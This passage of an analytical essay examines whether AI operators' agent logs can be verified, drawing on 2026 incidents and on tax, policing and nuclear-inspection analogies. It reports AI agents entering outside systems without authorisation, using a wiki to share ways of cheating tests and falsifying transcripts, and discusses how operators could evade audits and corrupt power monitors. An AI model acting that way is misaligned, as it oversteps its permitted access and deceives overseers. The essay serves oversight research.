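3. A public formula turns that number into a list of the entries, say 5% of them, that the operator must keep in full.
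4. The operator deletes the content of the others and keeps their fingerprints.

The order matters because an operator that knew the draw in advance could tidy up the chosen entries before sealing them. If the sample includes a share s of all entries, and n entries would reveal a violation, the chance of keeping at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For forty emails and a 5% sample, the chance of sampling at least one of the emails is about 87%, so splitting the list would work against the operator if it had logged them. If the operator drew the sample itself, it could repeat the draw until the sample contained none of the forty, which would take about eight attempts on average.

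For a single email with all 2,000 names, the chance is 5%. Sampling is good at finding repeated misconduct but is likely to miss a single serious act. The outsider could require full retention for the gravest categories, but that again raises the question of who assigns the categories.

To find an email that the harness never recorded, the outsider would have to draw the sample from the mail provider's list of deliveries instead. The provider would then disclose only a twentieth of them, which answers much of the privacy objection, but it would have to keep the complete list until the outsider drew the sample.

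## How often record-keepers leave things out

An outsider can sample a mail provider's deliveries only if the provider keeps the full list, which costs money and exposes people's correspondence. Like other independent records, the list is worth keeping only if operators omit damaging actions fairly often. If they rarely do, a clean log is already strong evidence that nothing damaging happened, and a second record adds almost nothing. Two people who accept Zhao and colleagues' proof may therefore want very different remedies because they disagree about how often operators omit things.

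Records can be missing or late for several reasons. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, and the customers hear nothing for three months. The harness may have accidentally failed to write the entry, as when SWE-agent dropped rejected tool calls. The entry may have been in the log, but nobody read it. Somebody may have read it in the first week but not told the customers until the twelfth. Or the operator may have deliberately removed the entry or kept quiet because of what it showed. The customers can't tell which of these happened while they wait, but only deliberate withholding justifies treating the operator as an adversary.

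### Agent incidents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during training or testing. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had taken over pages of a public wiki.

| Incident and dates | Who noticed first | Whose records settled it | What the operator's logs held | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: intrusion 11–13 July, disclosed 16 July, linked by OpenAI to its agents 20 July | Hugging Face | Both companies' records, compared | Agent transcripts and earlier alerts | Whether OpenAI supplied every relevant transcript |
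| Services Australia: access 18 June, notice 10 September | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI's; the agency then confirmed the weakness | The test run, unread for weeks | Whether anyone at OpenAI knew before August |
| Three Anthropic intrusions: the earliest in April, found 24 July, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Transcripts of the runs | The transcripts Anthropic has not published |
| A fourth Anthropic intrusion: January, found in August, disclosed in September | Anthropic | Anthropic's | A transcript that the first search missed | The same |
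| German wiki: from May, acknowledged by OpenAI 5 September | The wiki's moderators, who were deleting pages by June | The wiki's public records, then OpenAI's acknowledgement | OpenAI has not said | What OpenAI knew, and when |

None of the public evidence shows that an operator left its agents' actions out of its own log. In most of the publicly known cases, the operator had the record but did not read it or did not understand it.

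The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented case. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed it through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI had relevant evidence but had not made the connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, but its incident-response leaders did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

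On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating another alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among some preserved files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its responsibility through this request. The two companies had in effect reconciled their records by accident, since Hugging Face's showed what had happened and OpenAI's showed whose agents had done it. A company hiding an attack would be unlikely to ask the victim about it, so OpenAI seems to have failed to look for its agents' role rather than concealed it.

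OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, found three intrusions the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

This search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR. They revealed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. The first search had missed one of the four known intrusions, although Anthropic had held the transcript for about seven months. If a customer had asked in early August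 whether there were other cases, Anthropic could have sincerely given a wrong answer.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), another incident came to light when the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's testing.

### What a delay can show

After an OpenAI agent accessed the Services Australia website, which publishes statistics on the country's public health insurance, OpenAI failed to look for the incident promptly and disclosed it late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from documents that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. The agent entered the site on 18 June, US time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review spanning billions of runs, and emailed the agency on 10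 September. Of the 83 days between the access and the email, at most 54 passed before OpenAI identified the incident and at least 29 passed afterwards. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to see it.

OpenAI said it had used the time after August to establish the facts, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the way OpenAI notified the government unacceptable. OpenAI's first email said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its later statement, in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The two texts alone don't show whether OpenAI learned more in the meantime or was less than frank in its first email.

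Faster disclosure can leave too little time for analysis. Anthropic notified the affected organisations within three days of finding the first three intrusions, but later had to add a fourth. It also said that its claims about what its models believed had been too strong, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. Outsiders who treat every delay as concealment would push operators to report before they understand what happened.

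Long reporting delays are also common where no AI agents are involved. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the agency's own data breaches, which covered 165 notifications to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. The agency sent 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of the breach. This rate covers only breaches that the agency eventually reported. Australia's national audit office, ANAO, counted 6,042 privacy incidents at the agency over three years, while the agency reported 89 breaches in the last of those years. The gap doesn't show that the agency withheld reports, because Australian law requires notification only of breaches likely to cause serious harm, but the agency makes the first judgement about which breaches qualify.

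### The wiki and the allegation of silence

The German wiki is the closest of the 2026 cases to alleged withholding. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant programming site, using it as a message board to share ways of cheating on tests. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching for unauthorised agent activity. About half of the account names referred to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, and public server logs also pointed towards the company.

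OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Reuters also reported that officials at the company had known for weeks, and unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, which does not fully answer the employees' allegation. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why the company waited.

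The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI had told a regulator while staying silent in public; a later report would strengthen the case that OpenAI withheld the incident. In an earlier public statement, on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion, and disclosed that models had used a few accounts on other services. It did not mention the wiki, but outsiders don't know whether it had found the wiki activity by then.

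### Why the outside reviewers could not settle it

In July, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had asked OpenAI to give independent researchers the agents' complete records. OpenAI gave selected researchers a large part of them. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

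METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied the data. The reviewers missed a small fraction of the related activity because it was not in their datasets. When they raised this before publication, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The review did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident or the claims in OpenAI's own report.

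The reviewers could therefore learn much about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had given them everything. The agents had also made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, so even an honest operator's log can contain false entries. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. The prompt may matter to researchers, but its absence from a 37-page report is weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to hide anything. According to The Decoder, METR has said that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months.

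### Crash reports

A clearer case involves a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its cameras and sensors recorded this. Cruise reported the collision to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, but left out the dragging.

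Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Staff planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection disrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not conclude that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to the road-safety regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The law firm and the prosecutors reached different conclusions about intent, even though the video, the staff and their messages were available.

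*Benavides v. Tesla* involved a dispute over whether crash data existed. In 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida and seriously injured her companion. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered evidence of the upload from the car's computer. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla's lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied deliberate concealment.

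The jury found Tesla partly responsible and made it liable for about $243 million in damages. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so it does not establish whether Tesla failed to look for the data or withheld it. In both cases the vehicle had recorded the crash, and the problem arose when the company had to hand over the information. Tamper-evident logging can help with this form of omission. If an outsider had held a checkpoint covering the upload, the plaintiffs would have known from the start that a record existed.

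### Officers who decide when to record

Experiments with police body cameras have not measured omission directly. In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras are driven by officer discretion*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) analysed ten trials that randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not. The protocol required officers on camera shifts to record every encounter with the public. Many did not, so Ariel and colleagues grouped the trials by how much discretion officers had exercised, using criteria set in advance.

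| What officers did | Trials | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts | Standardised difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol | 3 | 37% lower | −0.35 (−0.61 to −0.08) |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts | 3 | 71% higher | 0.39 (0.14 to 0.65) |
| Departed from the protocol on both kinds of shift | 4 | No clear difference | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.15) |

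The difference between the first two rows is large, and supporters of mandatory recording can reasonably cite it. But the trials randomly assigned only the cameras, not whether officers followed the protocol, and forces whose officers ignored it may have differed in other ways. A group of three trials is also very small. The measure of force came from official reports, so a camera could change how officers filled in the forms as well as how they behaved.

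The study also doesn't show how many encounters went unrecorded, or why. An officer may leave a camera off to hide misconduct, to protect a victim's privacy, or because a fight started too quickly. The finding that applies to AI operators is that recording can have quite different effects depending on who decides when it is on.

### Software that deletes sales

There is much stronger evidence of deliberate, large-scale omission in shops and restaurants. The OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013) describes software that removes sales from electronic cash registers so that the owner pays less tax. Some of it, known as phantomware, is hidden in the register's own program, while other versions, called zappers, run from a separate device such as a memory stick. The software can delete selected cash sales and renumber the remaining receipts so that the books stay consistent, much as the operator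 removed the email and rebuilt the chain.

A crash might erase an hour of sales from a register, but it does not selectively delete cash sales and renumber the rest. Finding software that does this is therefore much better evidence of intent than finding a gap in the records. Vendors sell such software, which also suggests that many businesses want it.

The OECD reports that Sweden recovered €150 million through about 2,000 audits in four years, or about €75,000 per audit. It also cites a trade association's estimate that Canadian restaurants suppressed about 2.4 billion Canadian dollars of sales in 2009. Both figures are amounts of money, so neither gives the share of businesses that delete sales. The Swedish average is also weak evidence about other businesses if inspectors picked ones they already suspected.

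A restaurant gains a little from every cash sale it deletes, and customers who pay cash rarely ask for the record later. An AI operator, by contrast, would gain mainly from omitting the occasional damaging action, which someone may complain about. But changing a harness is about as easy as changing a cash register. Sales suppression shows that ordinary businesses will routinely omit records when they profit from it and expect no one to check, but it doesn't show that AI operators are in that position.

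### Why known cases give a misleading count

Counts of omissions are normally too low because a successful omission leaves no complaint, inquiry or news story. They also overrepresent clumsy omissions and those with a victim, a witness or an outside record. Counts of deliberate omissions can be too high if people mistake accidents for concealment, which is a good reason to count the two separately.

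The same bias affects the share of violations that operators omit, which is the q in the earlier formula. Let a be the chance that a violation comes to light if the operator logged it, and b the chance if the operator left it out. Among the violations that become known, the share that the operator had omitted is:

qb / (qb + (1 − q)a)

Suppose that operators omit half of all violations from their logs, and that 80% of logged violations become known but only 10% of omitted ones do. Omissions then make up about 11% of known violations, so an estimate based only on those would be too low by a factor of more than four. News coverage can have the opposite effect, because a cover-up is more newsworthy than a properly logged mistake. Press reports could therefore overstate the omission rate even while missing most omissions.

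In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic found its four intrusions by searching its own transcripts, and OpenAI found the Services Australia access the same way. Such a search can find only logged actions. If an agent had entered a system without leaving a transcript, and its target had noticed nothing, neither company's review would have found it. Evidence from outside the company can fill some of these gaps, though not every target leaves public records. The Paypers' *Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, used public records to find agents targeting another Australian health agency on 20 and 21 June.

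These cases support only a limited conclusion about frequency. Deliberate omission happens, and in some cash businesses it was common enough to support a market in software for it. Among the known AI incidents, failure to look and late disclosure are much better documented than withholding, for which the wiki is the main disputed case. This evidence justifies better monitoring and firm deadlines for notice, which are fairly cheap, but it does not by itself justify an independent record of every agent action. Few outsiders have been able to look for omissions, so the lack of proven cases is not evidence that omission is rare. The companies involved are also unusual in keeping millions of transcripts for research, and a firm that uses an agent to send invoices may keep much less.

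### A study that would give a rate

To estimate how often AI operators omit things, researchers would have to start from actions that the operators did not choose. A regulator with inspection powers could organise the study as follows:

1. It draws operators at random, instead of relying on volunteers or suspects.
2. The operators routinely send checkpoints to a log witness, and the regulator chooses a past month only after the witness holds that month's checkpoints.
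3. It draws a random sample of the agents' actions from records held by mail providers, banks and other outside services.
4. Reviewers who have not seen the logs classify each action as harmless or potentially damaging to the operator.
5. Other reviewers look for each action in the operator's log.

Accidental loss should affect harmless and damaging actions at about the same rate. Suppose a log is missing 20 of 10,000 harmless emails (0.2%) and 32 of 1,000 damaging ones (3.2%). At the 0.2% rate, accidents would explain about two of the 32. The other 30 suggest, but don't prove, that operators deliberately omit about 3% of damaging emails. Damaging emails might be sent in unusual ways that make software fail more often. Reviewers would have to check for that, for example by comparing the omission rates of harmless and damaging emails sent through the same tool.

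For actions in the log, the regulator could ask when staff first read the entry and when they told the people affected. From the answers, the regulator could tell whether staff failed to look at the log or read the entry and disclosed it late, but would need internal messages or access records to check those answers.

The study would have to be large, because damaging actions are rare. If reviewers check n independent damaging actions and find every one in the log, they can be 95% confident that the omission rate is below roughly:

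3 / n

Showing that the omission rate is below 1% would require a sample of 300 damaging actions. If one email in a thousand is damaging, finding that many would mean screening about 300,000 deliveries. The US tax authority already audits random samples of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to report, so a government could do this, but it would be expensive for a university.

Researchers could reduce the cost by creating the damaging actions themselves, with legal permission. They might email a firm's agent to ask for a fake confidential file that the firm had agreed to plant in its systems, then check whether the log records the agent's reply. They would know what the agent had sent because they would have the email. Few employees should know which file was planted, because a firm that recognised the test would take care to log the reply, and the result would then tend to understate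 ordinary omission. Neither design would measure how often operators omit actions inside their own systems, such as deleting a folder, because outsiders have no list of those actions to sample from.

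## Whether independent records reach the actions that matter

Auditors, like researchers, have no outside list of an operator's internal actions to compare with the log. Supporters of outside records think these records cover enough of an agent's work to make omission risky for operators. Sceptics reply that operators mostly want to hide actions no outsider sees, and that outsiders who do see an action may have no reason to record it or may depend on the operator for business.

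### Who else sees an action

Whether anyone could contradict an operator's log depends largely on where the action takes effect.

| Where the action takes effect | Who else sees it | What their record could show |
|---|---|---|
| At another company, as with a payment or an email | The bank or mail provider, and the recipient | The payment or delivery, but often not whether an agent or an employee made it |
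| On rented cloud computers | The cloud provider | The deletion of a server, but often not the reading of a file unless the customer switches on that kind of record |
| In the operator's own files and databases | Usually only the model provider, if the operator uses another company's model | The tool call the model proposed, but not what the harness then did |
| In an AI laboratory's own systems, by an agent that runs on the laboratory's own model | Usually nobody | Nothing |

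An operator can sometimes choose who else has a record of an action. If it sends email from its own mail server, for example, only the recipient has an independent record.

Nobody appears to have measured how agents' actions divide among these rows, but two large counts give some idea. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Software tools made up 67% of the collection and 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for payments are growing fast. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show whether any agent called a given tool.

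Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 actual tool calls made by customers' agents. Nearly half were for software engineering. Anthropic's model Claude classified only 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Much of what agents do is therefore work on code and files, where outsiders may see little. Outsiders could still see most of the actions that matter, since a mail provider, for example, would see an email to a customer. Neither count shows whether outside records cover a larger share of consequential actions than of all actions, or a smaller share, as they might if the most harmful actions are deletions and changes to code.

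The coverage of independent records will also change as agents' tools change. Stein attributes the growth in action tools to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. An agent with a browser can use a website as a person would, and the website may record the visit without recording that an agent made it.

### A model of coverage

Suppose that 60% of an agent's actions reach outside services, and that services issue receipts for 10% of those. A random omitted action then has a 6% chance of having a receipt. If the operator omits 20 actions at random and an auditor compares every receipt with the log, the chance of exposing at least one omission is:

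1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

More generally, let o be the share of actions that reach outside services, s the share of those that have receipts, n the number of omissions, and c the chance that anyone makes the comparison:

chance of exposure = c × (1 − (1 − os)ⁿ)

If an auditor checks only one period in five, the 71% falls to 14%. Receipts that nobody reconciles expose nothing.

The formula assumes that the operator omits actions independently and at random, which describes selective omission poorly. The next table uses the same invented percentages and assumes that an auditor always makes the comparison.

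| What the operator omits | Exposure if 10% of outside actions have receipts | Exposure if all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random actions | 71% | Almost 100% |
| One random action | 6% | 60% |
| 20 emails through the same mail provider | 10% | 100% |
| 20 actions that leave no outside trace | 0% | 0% |

The 20 emails have only a 10% chance of exposure because they share one provider, which either issues receipts or doesn't. That figure assumes the operator picked the provider without knowing whether it issued receipts. An operator that knows which providers issue receipts can reduce the chance to zero by picking one that doesn't.

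Wider adoption would make accidental omissions much easier to find, but it cannot expose an operator that omits only internal actions. How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to hide. It needs another party to pay a bribe or sell a customer list, but it can read payroll records or destroy evidence alone. A useful measure of coverage would therefore show, for each kind of harm, whether the operator could have caused it without leaving a record with an independent outsider.

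The assumption that only 10% of outside actions have receipts may be too pessimistic for payments, since banks keep statements whether or not they issue receipts to agents. The harder problem is access, because a customer whose data leaked usually cannot obtain a bank's records, though a regulator or court often can.

### Agents inside an AI laboratory

An AI company runs many of its agents on its own model, harness and computers. The operator is then also the model provider, so the provider's stored copies of the model calls, which matched the independent ledger kept by Dai and colleagues, belong to the operator.

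Model providers also see the least of what customer-built agents do, although these are the agents they are most independent of. Anthropic can follow a whole task in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but it has no reliable way to link the separate requests of an agent that a customer has built. It also cannot tell whether a financial trade that its model ordered went through. A provider's fullest records therefore cover agents that run on its own software, and when its staff use those agents internally, nobody else has a copy of the records.

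An agent inside a laboratory that altered the data for a training run, or the settings of a safety test, could affect millions of later users without contacting any outside service. If only 5% of the laboratory's agent actions reached outside services and 10% of those had receipts, the chance of exposing at least one of 20 randomly omitted actions would be just under 10%.

Hugging Face and the German wiki's moderators noticed OpenAI's agents in 2026 because the agents had left the company's systems. If the agents had changed only OpenAI's files, neither would have seen anything.

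### Bills, power meters and network taps

Outsiders who can't see individual actions may still see total usage. Suppose a model provider bills an operator for 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but the operator's log accounts for only 46 million. The other 4 million may come from an unlogged agent or from failed calls that the harness retried. If the operator omits a single email from the log, the few hundred tokens the model used to propose it will be indistinguishable from retries. A script that sends email without using a model adds nothing to the bill. When a laboratory runs its own model on its own computers, there is no outside bill to check.

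Researchers who want to verify international agreements on AI have studied physical measurements for the same purpose. The operator's software cannot falsify the readings of a power meter outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used these traces to distinguish the training of AI models from inference (running a finished model) and from other computing, with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data.

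Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether measuring supply current could catch an operator that hides training among declared inference. The monitor learned only from examples of the declared work, with none of training. Kimpson ran it on a day of recordings in which bursts of training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with inference. It detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

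This monitor relies on recordings to define normal work. Inspectors have to make them on the operator's own chips, so the operator can defeat the monitor by corrupting them. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on declared work. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem.

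A more basic difficulty for agent logs is that an agent's work is itself inference. If the operator has declared that its chips run agents, emailing a customer list to a buyer probably draws much the same current as emailing an invoice. The monitor might reveal undeclared training at a laboratory, but it was not built to distinguish one agent's action from another's.

Total energy use is less informative still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a power reading cannot exclude. The difficulty is that the same number of operations can use very different amounts of energy, depending on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. Ignoring the limit set by the chip's spare capacity, their result is:

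hidden work ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared work + overhead) / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, r_hidden is the least a hidden operation could use, and overhead is the uncertainty about energy used for things like cooling. If an operator declares 100 operations that could plausibly use 2 to 3 joules each, an inspector has to accept any reading up to 300 joules. If those operations actually use only 200 joules, the operator can use the other 100 to run 100 hidden operations at 1 joule each.

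Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. With the strictest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. At that limit, a data centre with 10,000 chips could still hide as much work as 590 chips can do, which is more than enough to run an unlogged agent.

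Records of network traffic come closer to showing single actions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre, while the operator kept the data. An auditor could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the work the operator had declared without showing it to the auditor.

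Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. If the operator misreported only one record in a million, the same number of checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. So random checks are better at catching repeated misreporting than a single omitted email, unless the auditor has a reason to look at a particular hour or recipient.

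The device would record nothing about a folder deleted inside the data centre. It also relies on physical monitoring to ensure that no traffic leaves by another route. The operator would have to store everything the device fingerprints, which raises the same privacy objection as complete logs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

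### Correct declarations and complete ones

A careful check of declared activity can miss a great deal, as nuclear inspectors learned in 1991. Until then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had mainly verified that the nuclear material a country declared was where the country said it was. Iraq had accepted these inspections, but after the Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had also been running a large secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited.

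The IAEA then gave much more attention to whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors receive more information, visit more places and take environmental samples. If a country agrees to the protocol, the IAEA may eventually conclude that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use, but it limits its conclusion to declared material if the country has only the older kind of comprehensive agreement.

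Auditors of AI agents could word their conclusions in the same way. "The logged emails complied with the policy" is a finding about declared actions, while "all emails complied" requires evidence that the declaration was complete. That evidence is harder to get for AI agents than for nuclear programmes. Enriching uranium takes buildings, specialised equipment and time, and it can leave particles that inspectors detect years later, whereas an agent can delete a folder in a second and leave no trace outside the company.

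*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, makes the same division for AI. Inspectors would have to check that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and separately that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

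Evidence that relies on people could be ready soonest, but its value depends on how many accomplices the operator needs and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to bypass the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. They also note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. An operator that refused to let an auditor meter its data centre could face the same presumption.

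All of this concerns thousands of chips running for months. Even at that scale, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that it is hard to exempt small data centres from inspection, because operators can combine several of them for one large job. An agent needs far less computing power than a large training run, so an operator could hide one somewhere much smaller. Measuring computing use could reveal a large unlogged fleet of agents, but to find a single unlogged action, an auditor still needs a record from someone who saw it.

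### Why a service would issue receipts

The people who see an action have to be willing to record it for others. No service had adopted Sello by 2026, and Figuera sees no inherent reason for services to do so without one of three incentives:

- A regulator could require receipts, perhaps under the logging and retention duties in the EU AI Act.
- Payment systems for agents could refuse to settle a transaction unless the service issues a receipt.
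- Services that issue receipts could earn more trust and charge higher prices.

The AI Act would not be enough by itself, because its logging duties do not apply to a mail service that an agent calls. Tying receipts to payment looks more promising, since a service would have to issue receipts to be paid, but this would not cover actions that involve no payment. Services could charge more for providing receipts only if their customers cared about them, and many services are paid by the operators whose omissions a receipt might expose.

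### Paying customers to ask for receipts

Tax authorities have long dealt with a similar problem. A shop can hide a sale only if the customer doesn't ask for a receipt, and most customers have no reason to ask. In October 2007, the Brazilian state of São Paulo began rewarding customers who had their taxpayer number put on a receipt. They got a tax rebate and could enter monthly lotteries. They could also check online whether the shop had reported the receipt, and file a complaint if it had not.

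*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) compared retailers, which sell mostly to the public, with wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms. The programme raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years. Tax revenue rose by 9.3% after the state paid the rewards. The state did not assign the programme at random, so the estimate depends on wholesalers being a fair comparison.

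The threat of complaints seems to have mattered as well as the money. Shops reported 7% more receipts and 3% more revenue after their first complaint. Naritomi also found larger effects in sectors with many customers and many small sales. A shop can offer customers a discount to go without a receipt, but each customer who accepts then knows about the evasion.

If each customer has an independent 1% chance of reporting the shop, the chance that at least one does is about 99% for 500 customers but only 3% for three. An operator whose agent relies on one mail provider, one bank and one cloud company is like the shop with three customers, because it has few parties to win over and each may value its business. Collusion becomes harder when an action passes through several services, which is why Figuera wants many independent services to issue receipts.

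São Paulo could pay shoppers from the extra tax their receipts brought in, but receipts for agents' actions would not raise tax revenue. A regulator could instead pay the recipient of an agent's email for submitting a record missing from the operator's log, and recover the cost from fines. That would help when the recipient is a victim or a bystander, but a buyer of stolen data would have good reason to decline the reward.

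### Moving the omission elsewhere

Comparing records may also lead people to misreport something else. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority first used outside records on a large scale. The authority compared firms' declared revenue with reports from their customers, banks and card companies. In 2011 and 2012, it sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms that had declared too little to correct their returns.

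Only 10% to 20% of the firms filed a correction. Those that did raised their declared revenue, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected little additional tax. They favoured costs that were hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs". The corrections were for past tax years, so the firms could change only what they had reported, not what they had done.

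An operator could respond to outside records by moving the actions it wants to hide to channels those records don't cover. If mail providers began to issue receipts, for example, it might log every email faithfully and use shared folders or its own servers for those actions. An auditor would then find that the operator's email log matched the receipts exactly, but would learn little about the other channels. Outside records would put more pressure on the operator if they covered several routes to the same harm, even if they covered each one less thoroughly.

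The notices also suggest how auditors should use a discrepancy. Firms corrected 93 cents of each missing dollar when the notice stated how much revenue the authority had found, but only 36 cents when it gave no figure. An auditor who finds three unlogged emails could therefore ask the operator to complete its log before revealing which emails they are. If the operator adds only one, the auditor learns something about the operator's honesty as well as its software.

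Outside records can also be false. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) describes firms in Ecuador that exist only to sell fake receipts, which their clients use to claim false deductions. Carrillo and colleagues found that these transactions are widespread and prevalent among large firms. The transactions cluster at round numbers, at the end of the tax year and just below the thresholds above which payments must go through the financial system, so investigators can look for similar patterns.

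A service can collude in selective omission simply by not issuing a receipt. This is easier than issuing a false one, and it leaves no false document for an investigator to find. As long as most services issue no receipts at all, a missing receipt will also look normal.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Somebody then has to compare the records and report what is missing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors skipped some measurements.

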